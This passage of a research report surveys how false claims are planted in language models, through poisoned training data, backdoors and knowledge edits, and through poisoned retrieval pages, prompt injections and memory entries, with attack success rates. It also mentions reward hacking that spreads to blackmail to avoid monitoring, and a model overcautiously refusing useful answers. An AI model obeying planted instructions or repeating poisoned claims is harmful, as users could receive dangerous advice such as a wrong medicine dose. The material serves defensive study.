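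Search results could also override what a model had learned in training. SDF models asserted the planted claim much less often when a simulated search returned the true account, and the unedited model often adopted the false claim when the search supported it. For most classes of claim, the two effects were about equally strong. A chatbot with "200 mg" planted in its weights might therefore answer "20 mg" whenever it finds the official leaflet, and give the planted dose only when search is off or returns nothing useful.

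### Whether a model "knows" that a planted claim is false

A truth probe might expose the poisoning if a model repeated a planted claim but still represented it internally as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites earlier research that gives some support for this, showing that models represent truth approximately as a direction in their activations and that pushing activations along this direction makes models more truthful.

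But the standard probe described earlier classed most planted claims as true even when they were only in the system prompt, and models prompted this way often dropped the claims when challenged. A "true" result from the probe is therefore weak evidence that a model believes a claim.

Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter version, which they call an adversarial probe. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The planted true facts made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising material from the synthetic documents.

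This probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, including nearly all those planted by prompting or AlphaEdit. It missed every SDF claim about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The probe found no weighted sum of the activations that reliably separated the missed claims from true statements.

The probe may flag a claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The team broke down a similar probe with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that are easier to interpret. Some features concerned false statements, but others concerned hypothetical scenarios or how normal something was. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than web text, so the probe may have partly picked up their style, which an attacker's comments might not share.

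A developer investigating a suspected attack would also find this probe hard to build. Slocum and colleagues could train it because they had planted dozens of facts in the model themselves and knew which were false. In a real case, the developer doesn't yet know which claims were planted. A wrong dose for an obscure medicine is also plausible, and if the model never learned that the maximum is 20 mg, it has no contrary knowledge for a probe to find.

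An auditor could instead look for general damage to how the model represents the difference between true and false statements. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a probe on an unaltered Llama-3 8B gave obviously true statements an average score of 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. SDF on three false claims shrank the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on conversations about booking flights left it at 0.88, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a smaller gap isn't good evidence of planted falsehoods.

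### Evidence that planted beliefs are shallower

Later research found that some planted beliefs pass such tests but don't affect the model as real ones should. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, which means passing a task's automatic checks by cheating. Models that learn to cheat in training can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, for example by using blackmail to avoid being monitored. Earlier research had found that telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable prevents this spread.

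Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training a belief into the weights. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents, some 200 million tokens, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, including debate. They then trained it on coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so that it learned to cheat. If it had really held the belief, learning to cheat should not have made it behave badly elsewhere. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, while models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Instructions in the prompt still reduced misalignment, which training on the documents had failed to do.

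This was a value judgement that conflicted with a strong existing association, and Slocum and colleagues had warned that their results might not extend to such beliefs. When Jose and Stastny used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the models' answers to direct questions, but not their behaviour in later tasks or on loosely related questions. The evidence for deep belief is therefore strongest for specific factual claims, such as the result of a vote or the dose of a medicine, and weaker for opinions.

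### From a laboratory edit to a poisoned web page

Like an attack on training data, SDF teaches the model through text alone, but it uses far more text than an attacker could easily supply. Beliefs usually took hold after 1 to 5 million tokens of synthetic documents. A million tokens is 20,000 comments of about 50 tokens each, and at the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to post about 500,000 comments for that many to reach the final dataset. Those million tokens would make up only 0.00001% of a pretraining dataset of 10 trillion tokens, whereas half of the documents in SDF support the claim.

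Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs much more successfully with documents that stated the claim directly and never contradicted it. Varying the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly increased its use of the claim in indirect tasks. An attacker who pastes one sentence about Zelvorin into thousands of comments might therefore get a model that recites the wrong dose but doesn't use it in calculations. Such a model could still harm someone who asks only for the maximum dose.

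Other results favour the attacker. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with invented ones, or removing them, made no clear difference, so a claim may not need a respectable source. Models with up to 72 billion weights were at least as easy to influence as smaller ones from the same families. The best predictor of success was how plausible the false answer already was to the unedited model.

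SDF and poisoned web text also differ in timing. SDF usually comes last, after the developer has finished turning the model into an assistant, while poisoned web text comes before all of post-training. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, SFT removed most of the effect of planted opinions, and later training can also weaken deliberate edits. Synthetic documents can still have an effect when they come earlier. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites work by Tice and colleagues, who found that models behaved worse after training on documents about misaligned AI in pretraining or midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. But that experiment tested conduct rather than a factual claim, and Jose and Stastny cite a study in which the effects of similar training often did not survive post-training.

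Real training data would also contain accurate pages about Zelvorin, while the synthetic documents all agree with one another. Warnings attached to the false text seem to help surprisingly little. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. This happened in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and also with claims labelled as fiction.

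One false claim used to test models was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic 100 metres. According to Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models still expressed the false beliefs 39.9% of the time on average across six claims, even with specific corrections such as the name of the real winner. If the same happens in pretraining, an article headed "No, the maximum dose of Zelvorin is not 200 mg" could help teach a model the wrong figure, especially if the article never gives the right one.

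## Planting a false claim in what the model retrieves

An attacker who plants text for retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. The attacker needs only a few pages that the system fetches when someone asks the question, rather than thousands of comments or a new model release.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

Most later research on this route builds on Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack. They set two conditions for a planted text. The retriever has to return it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition).

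They wrote the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses M questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each question Qᵢ. They then look for the set of planted texts, Γ, that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 𝟙[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ].

D is the original database, and D ∪ Γ is that database with the planted texts added. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts that the retriever scores as closest to the question, and LLM(…) is the answer that the model gives after reading them. 𝟙 equals 1 if that answer matches the attacker's and 0 if it doesn't. The expression is the attack success rate, the share of target questions on which the model gives the attacker's answer.

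An outsider can't solve this problem exactly without seeing the database or the model's weights, so Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts. To meet the generation condition, GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and tried again if a model that read only this passage still answered correctly. This took about two attempts on average. To meet the retrieval condition, the team put a second piece of text in front of the passage to raise its score with the retriever. In "white-box" tests, they tuned this piece using the retriever's weights. In "black-box" tests, they had no access to the retriever and used the target question as the second piece, reasoning that a question is most similar to itself.

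They also tested the two parts of the planted text, the question and the false passage, separately on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with a database drawn from Wikipedia. When they planted only the question, the retriever returned the planted texts every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer in 3% of cases. When they planted only the false passage, the model gave that answer in 69% of cases, because the retriever missed about half of the texts. When they planted both, it did so in 97% of cases.

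### Five planted texts among millions

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of three datasets. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and MS-MARCO's database contains web documents. For each question, the team planted five texts and the retriever returned five. The table gives black-box attack success rates for five of the eight models.

| Dataset | Texts in the database | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
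|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% | 92% | 97% | 88% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 92% | 89% | 96% | 89% |

These figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because a program counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. In one case, GPT-4 said the false answer was true "in an alternate universe" and then named the right person. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

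The size of the database hardly mattered. With a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. The retriever gives the model only the texts that best match the question, so a planted text has to outscore only the few genuine ones that are also close matches.

The attack's success did depend on how much of the retrieved text was false. When the attacker planted five texts and the retriever returned five, the model usually read almost nothing else. Zou and colleagues then varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three and 90% with four. Retrieving more documents also weakened the attack, since only five of them could be false. But when the retriever returned 50 texts for each HotpotQA question, so that at least nine in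 ten were genuine, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

### Attacks that need one text

Planting five texts per question takes more work than planting one, and a cluster of similar passages is easier to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also argue that PoisonedRAG depends on planted texts outnumbering those that support the right answer. For most of the 50 ordinary questions they checked, fewer than three of the five retrieved texts supported the right answer, so five planted texts would easily outnumber them.

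The CorruptRAG attack uses a single text. PoisonedRAG's passages mostly assert the false answer, while CorruptRAG's text also presents the correct answer as out of date, which can lead the model to discount the genuine texts beside it. In a second version, a language model rewrites the material as a coherent passage so that it can also affect answers to related questions. Across three datasets and four models, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 52% to 83% for PoisonedRAG when it was limited to one black-box text.

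The difference grew when the team added more texts with the right answer to the context. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%.

*One Shot Dominance* (EMNLP 2025) describes a different attack, AuthChain, which targets complex questions, where a text about only one part of the question may rank poorly. A language model lists the people, places and events in the question and the links between them, then writes a document that covers them all. A further step adds signs of authority, such as an institution's endorsement and a recent date. Averaged over six models, one such document per question succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions, compared with about 60%, 45% and 56% for a single PoisonedRAG text.

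A smaller experiment in the same study measured the effect of signs of authority. It used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without any documents, and each false document was a genuine one with the answer changed. GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9% of the time when half the documents in the context were correct, and 2.5% of the time when three quarters were. Adding signs of authority to the false documents raised these figures to 55.5% and 46.1%. A page that merely states the wrong dose of a well-documented medicine should therefore have little effect on such a model, but one that looks like a recent notice from a regulator could have a large effect.

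### When the attacker doesn't know the question

All three attacks start from a question the attacker already knows. Differences in how real users word that question are a fairly small obstacle. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, PoisonedRAG's success fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. Earlier conversation made more difference. AuthChain's success against GPT-3.5 dropped to between 54% and 61% when three rounds of related dialogue came before the question, possibly because the dialogue contained evidence for the right answer.

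Deep-research agents write their own search queries, which makes them harder to predict. They split a question into many searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often lead back to the same few pages. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, and 17% to 23% of the web addresses retrieved were on sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. An attacker who adds a comment to such a page doesn't need to know what anyone will ask.

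The team tested this without touching the live web. Their software intercepted real search results and, whenever a chosen page appeared, added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the short summary that the search engine returned. They then measured the two conditions separately:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure),

where exposure means that the search returned the altered page, and mention means that the report named the invented product. For one system, Co-STORM, this was 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31% of reports. Across the three systems, reports named the product in 38% to 51% of the runs in which the altered page appeared.

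Success varied widely by subject. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in at least two thirds of the reports whose searches returned the altered page, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the searches almost never returned the same public page twice, so an attacker couldn't predict which page to edit. In a later test with 460 questions about medical supplements, about 10% of reports recommended a nonexistent compound.

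GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, wrote the reports in the main experiment, so the second factor in the formula may be lower for newer systems. The first factor also differs between products. Pages that the public can post to made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% in those from OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers did not attack either product, because that would have required planting false text on the live web.

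### How newer models handle planted search results

The original PoisonedRAG experiments used models from 2023 and earlier. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 much more recent models, though none as new as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and gave each model a search tool that returned real Google results with one to three planted pages at the top. An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended the attacker's product.

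Overall success ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. The average was 13.4%, far below the rates in the PoisonedRAG experiments. Success varied widely with the kind of planted material.

| What the attacker planted | Average over 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model, hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
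| A false claim, hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that appears to come from an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that appear to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An institutional page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the number of different sources mattered more than repetition or rank. The attack succeeded 39% of the time when one source made the false claim, 55% when two apparently separate sources did, and 77% when three did. Repeating a single source or moving the three planted pages further down the list of ten results had almost no effect.

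These percentages cover only the second factor, the chance of success once the planted page is in the results, because Chen and colleagues assumed the attacker had already achieved the ranking. They also counted only recommendations, which can miss weaker effects. In 15% of the failed attacks that used pages citing one another, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites, wrote questions about the events in them, and removed any question that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several other articles supported the right answer and the model could search without limit. It rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and it remained confident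 in its wrong answers.

The gap between the two studies is probably due in part to what the models already knew, though the models and tasks also differ. Chen and colleagues asked about real subjects and suggest that GPT-5.4-mini resisted partly because it searched little and relied on its training. A model's training tells it nothing about an invented world. In this respect, an obscure medicine like Zelvorin is closer to the invented websites than to a well-known product.

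The same model can also be robust in one task and easy to mislead in another. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, and planted three pages praising one that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost never recommended a planted product, recommended the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but its caution also made it unhelpful when no pages were planted. In ten such searches, it never gave a useful answer, and in eight of them it dismissed OpenClaw, a real agent program, or OpenClaw's skills.

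### Planted pages on public chatbots

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described how he had tricked several public chatbots with one page on his website. The page ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put Germain first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the page took 20 minutes to write, and within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in Google Search were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, although Gizmodo notes that Claude may just have been slower to pick it up.

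Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) covers the case, but its title points to the wrong route. A day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a model on it and release the result, so the claim almost certainly arrived through search. Later changes in the answers also fit this explanation. A reader commenting there on 25 February reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, now described the article as deliberately fake. Gizmodo found that Google's AI Overview had stopped naming Germain and answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating.

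The posts that Liu and colleagues planted also reached most of the AI-search services they monitored within a week. Like Germain's ranking, those posts had little competing content, so other planted claims should match their speed more closely than their success rate.

Some companies already benefit from the same weakness without inventing a subject. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cites a study of searches for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov report that after a draft of their paper became public, several online communities said people were posting material to manipulate chatbots' answers. One forum about medical supplements changed its moderation practices as a result.

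### False claims and hidden instructions

A retrieved page can also carry a prompt injection, which is an instruction to the model disguised as ordinary content. A page with a false claim about Zelvorin might list the maximum dose as 200 mg without telling the model how to answer. A page with a prompt injection would instruct the model to answer "200 mg" regardless of what is on the other pages. Both attacks enter through the context, but the false claim works because the model accepts bad evidence, while the injection works because the model follows instructions from an untrusted source.

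Older models were vulnerable to both planted instructions and planted false claims. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded on 62% to 93% of questions, depending on the dataset. By 2026, the instructions that Chen and colleagues hid in web pages worked in only 0.3% of cases. The tests differ in many ways, so they don't measure the improvement exactly. Chen and colleagues also compared instructions with false claims directly, by hiding one or the other in the same places on the same pages. On Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction succeeded 2.3% of the time and the false claim 18.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise and refuse suspicious commands, which doesn't help against a false claim that contains no command.

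Prompt injections and false claims also differ in how easily they are detected. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to screen retrieved texts for attacks. It caught 95% of the prompt injections but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean texts in the CorruptRAG test. A developer's report of good resistance to prompt injection is therefore weak evidence of resistance to false claims. *SafeSearch* (2025), a set of 300 test cases for search agents, lists misinformation and prompt injection as separate types of risk.

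The distinction also matters to someone tracing a wrong answer. If they open the cited page, they can usually see a false claim, and might have believed it too. An injected instruction may be invisible in a browser, so the page can look harmless even though it caused the answer.

### What the attacker pays

Planting a claim for retrieval takes very little text. PoisonedRAG's five passages come to roughly 200 words per question, and CorruptRAG and AuthChain need only one text. Poisoning training data takes far more text, and in experiments by Graf and colleagues, later training removed most of its effect. An attacker who targets retrieval can also ask the chatbot the question the next day and rewrite the page if the attack failed.

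The effect is narrow, however. When Zou and colleagues asked their poisoned system 1,000 other questions, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed in the black-box test. An attacker who wants to influence 100 unrelated questions needs at least 100 texts, or 500 with PoisonedRAG. A page about Zelvorin's maximum dose might never be retrieved when a user asks how many tablets to pack for a month abroad, whereas a model with the false dose in its weights could use it in that calculation. Editing a popular forum thread affects answers across a whole topic, but only if searches on that topic keep returning the thread.

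Ranking is the larger and less predictable part of the attacker's effort. The laboratory attacks add texts directly to a database, while on the open web the attacker has to get a page into the search results and keep it there. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov point out that this is hard enough to support a search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year. Ranking may take no effort on a subject that no other pages cover, as Germain found. On a contested subject, the attacker has to keep contending with other publishers, moderators and changes to the search engine. If the page drops out of the results, the false claim no longer reaches the model unless an agent has already saved it in its memory.

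## How long a planted claim lasts

A false claim planted in training data has to survive the rest of the developer's training. It then lasts as long as people use that model, or longer if it passes into later models. A false claim planted for retrieval lasts while a search index lists the page and ranks it high enough for the model to read, or while an assistant keeps the claim in its long-term memory.

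### Through SFT and preference training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted behaviour survives when a developer turns a base model into an assistant. They pretrained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of each model's training data, or 100 million tokens. They then applied SFT, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that makes preferred replies more probable than rejected ones.

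The poison consisted of chats between a user and an assistant. An outsider can't know which chat format a developer will use, so the team wrote the chats in the formats of five other models. They tested four goals separately.

| Goal | What the planted chats taught | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Reply with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of replies to prompts with the trigger were gibberish. |
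| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Except at the smallest size, models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack. |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | Models were no less safe than clean ones. |
| Belief manipulation | Favour one product over its rival, or get a factual comparison wrong | No | Models favoured the planted answers more often than clean ones did. |

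The gibberish attack also survived when poison was only 0.001% of the data. In the jailbreaking test, the models had never reliably learned to comply with harmful requests, and the trigger often made them write incoherent text instead. That result therefore doesn't show that post-training removes backdoors.

To test belief manipulation, Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, trained on 40 and tested on the other ten. After SFT and DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both. On the test questions, poisoned models assigned the planted answer a higher probability than the true or rival one more often than clean models did. The team gives the increases only in a chart, where they are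 no more than about 25 percentage points.

Belief manipulation differs from the other attacks because it has no trigger. Post-training examples tend not to weaken a backdoor because they rarely contain its trigger, but any accurate text about the size of Texas can weaken the planted belief. The belief can affect everyone who asks about Texas, but a tester can also find it by asking the right question. Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor were indistinguishable from clean ones.

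Zhang and colleagues called an effect persistent if poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones after post-training. For the base models, they reported only sample replies, so their results don't show how much of each effect survived. This may partly explain why their findings look stronger than those of Graf and colleagues, whose two largest models kept less than 15% of the planted shift after SFT. The two teams also used different SFT data and model sizes, and Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of companies. Graf and colleagues used all the poison in each run on one pair, while Zhang and colleagues divided theirs among dozens, so a smaller dose per pair does not explain the gap.

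### Whether later finetuning erases an edit

Knowledge edits make it easier to measure how much survives, because researchers can test each false fact before and after further training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND (in which a second network calculates the change to the weights). They then finetuned the models on unrelated questions. Across 254 combinations of model, method and settings, finetuning usually made the edits less successful, but the size of the drop varied widely.

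The table gives the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on a question-answering dataset. LoRA is a kind of finetuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights.

| Model | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After finetuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

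Full finetuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of those in the other two models. It even raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL from 77.9% to 81.2%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some edits had been blocking others and that finetuning erased the blocking edits.

The team also found that a model doesn't necessarily return to its original answer when it loses an edit. When asked where the engraver Laurent Cars had worked, one model answered "Paris" originally, "Philadelphia" after editing and "London" after finetuning. So if a chatbot stops giving 200 mg as the maximum dose of Zelvorin, its new answer could also be wrong. In the examples the team examined, edits towards common words such as "English" tended to survive, while edits towards rare words tended to disappear.

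Edits seem to fade partly because they change the model so little. Cheng and colleagues compared activations before and after each step and found that editing caused small changes, concentrated in and after the edited layers, while finetuning caused larger changes throughout the model, in a nearly unrelated direction.

Models retain facts learned in pretraining better than facts added later by editing. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how well GPT-2 XL recalled 50 edited facts and 100 pretraining facts after four kinds of finetuning. Editing reduced recall of the pretraining facts from 100% to about 80%, and finetuning left it near that level. The model generally forgot many more of the edited facts during finetuning. A test with Llama3-8B gave similar results.

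A false dose learned from web pages in pretraining should behave more like an ordinary fact than like one inserted by editing, so it may fade more slowly than the studies of edits suggest. But Wen and Zhang chose ordinary facts for which the model's confidence was very high, and those facts had probably appeared in many documents. A claim about Zelvorin from a few hundred comments would have much less support.

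The order of later training and which layers it changes also matter, though the evidence on layers conflicts. Wen and Zhang preserved edits by finetuning only layers far from the edited one. Cheng and colleagues tested 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 and found that 90.6% still worked after finetuning every layer, but only 60.3% did after finetuning just the layers AlphaEdit had not changed. They suggest that when fewer layers can change, each layer changes more, which disrupts facts that depend on several layers together.

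### Into the next model

When a developer trains a new model from random weights, nothing carries over directly from the old weights. The planted claim can get into the new model only through its training data, which may include text that an earlier model generated.

This seems to happen rarely with ordinary poisoning. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that less than 0.1% of the text generated by poisoned models contained the planted content, even when up to 40% of those models' own training data was poisoned. The rate is low because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts the developer uses to generate text. A set of prompts on general subjects would seldom mention Zelvorin, but a developer who generated a large collection of text about medicines could reproduce the wrong dose many times.

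A developer may also use distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies of classifiers in which backdoors passed from teacher to student. The attackers in those studies designed the backdoors to survive distillation, for instance by simulating it in advance. Someone who can only post comments on websites has far less control over what a student learns.

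### When a planted page stops working

A planted page stops affecting answers when it leaves the search index, when it drops out of the results given to the model, or when the model bases its answer on other sources.

If the publisher deletes the page, the search engine may keep showing an old summary of it until its crawler returns. Claims that appeared only in a summary rarely misled the models Chen and colleagues tested, but such claims often got into deep-research reports, so deletion may take longer to work on some systems than on others.

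A search provider can act faster by blocking the whole domain, since that covers every page. A site owner who blocks only OpenAI's search crawler achieves less. OpenAI notes that the site can still appear as a navigational link, and that robots.txt may not apply when a user's request makes ChatGPT open a page, so a user who pastes in the Zelvorin page's address could still put the false dose in the model's context.

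Lowering a planted page's rank helps only if the page drops out of the results the model reads, because position within those results mattered little in Chen and colleagues' tests. New reliable pages can push a planted page out or give the model a reason to reject it. They are less effective against text that describes the right answer as outdated, as CorruptRAG's does. A new leaflet for Zelvorin might therefore not be enough if the attacker's page contains a fake report of a more recent dose change.

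The attacker can restart the effect by publishing the same text elsewhere, because a block on one domain doesn't cover a new domain or a mirror (a copy of the site at another address). The new page still has to get into the index and rank well, so the false dose may disappear from answers for a while and then return. Mirrors under different names might make the claim more convincing than before, because it would appear to come from several sources.

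### When an assistant remembers the claim

Many assistants save notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. If a note contains a planted claim, the claim can outlast the page it came from, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Turning off search doesn't remove the note, so a user who still gets "200 mg" with search off could wrongly conclude that the model learned the dose in training.

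Companies have already tried to use this kind of memory for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, written to plant a recommendation. Many websites had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, and the researchers traced the technique to free tools marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

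Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It says the attempts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and some behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. These links differ from a poisoned search result because the assistant receives the instruction as if the user had typed it.

For a page or document to have the same effect, the assistant has to save the claim, retrieve it in a later conversation and use it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately. They hid instructions in otherwise ordinary documents that told the assistant to save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the false preference or belief in 99.8% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. A simpler attack, disguised as a user review, succeeded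 in 4.2% of tests on GPT-5.5 and 0.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Saved memories mattered mostly when the later conversation was on a related subject. Across six models, the memory system retrieved the false memory in 90% to 95% of related conversations but only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. When the false memory was retrieved in a related conversation, it influenced that conversation 42% to 85% of the time. With all three steps combined, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model.

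Pulipaka and colleagues planted memories about users, so these figures may not apply to a general claim about a medicine. An attacker could rewrite the claim as one about the user, such as "the user's doctor has confirmed a maximum of 200 mg of Zelvorin a day". The assistant would then have a reason specific to that user to prefer the false dose to the official one.

Deleting the original note may not remove a planted claim. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persistence, in which the system retrieves the first poisoned entry again, from propagation, in which later sessions create new poisoned entries or add the poison to harmless ones. For example, an agent might save a note containing a planted instruction to copy invoices to an outside address. If it follows the instruction the next week and saves a record of what it did, that record can preserve the instruction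 after someone deletes the first note.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks, adding the poison to one tool result in each sequence. All five were susceptible, to different degrees. The team kept retrieved memories out of the record that each session saved, so a system couldn't spread the poison just by copying old memories. Products that save whole conversations may not exclude retrieved memories.

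A claim can also lose its source once it is saved in memory. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents retrieve saved entries without checking where they came from. An investigator can look up a web page by its address, but a saved note such as "the maximum is 200 mg" may not have one. Microsoft advises users to check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Deleting a memory is much easier than changing a model's weights, but each affected user has to do it.

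### From search results into a training crawl

A page that affects search for only a few weeks can remain available for training much longer. One crawl can supply pages for both search and training, and public archives keep copies of pages that are no longer on the web.

Common Crawl doesn't edit its archive files after publishing them. Skrenta (2025) explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that when a publisher asks for material to be removed, the organisation leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public tools and indexes. The copies in the old files remain. According to Press Gazette, Common Crawl had agreed to remove material from The New York Times and a group of Danish publishers, but The Atlantic later reported that material from both was still available.

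Suppose the attacker's Zelvorin page goes online in March, Common Crawl copies it in April, and a search provider blocks it in May. Chatbots stop finding the page, but a developer who uses the April crawl a year later may still train on it. If the page's owner corrects the dose in June, a later crawl can add the corrected version, but the archive will still contain the false one.

A single archived page is unlikely to change a model's answer, since planting a belief seems to take thousands of documents. The risk is greater when an attacker has published many versions of a claim to keep it in search results. Developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training, which would eliminate exact copies, but reworded ones could remain. Even if the attacker wrote these only to replace pages on blocked domains, there could be enough of them to plant the claim in a model trained on them.

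## What it means for an answer to come from memory or from a document

When a model's weights and its context both contain the false dose of Zelvorin, comparing the answer with the retrieved page doesn't show which copy the model used. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can produce a matching answer from memory if it learned the page's content in training. Finding the claim in the training data doesn't identify the source either, because it shows only that the model could have recalled the claim.

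It is more useful to define the source of an answer by what would change it. The documents are a source if removing the claim from them makes the answer less likely. The weights are a source if the answer would have been less likely had the developer trained the model in the same way on the same data but without the planted text.

### Two interventions

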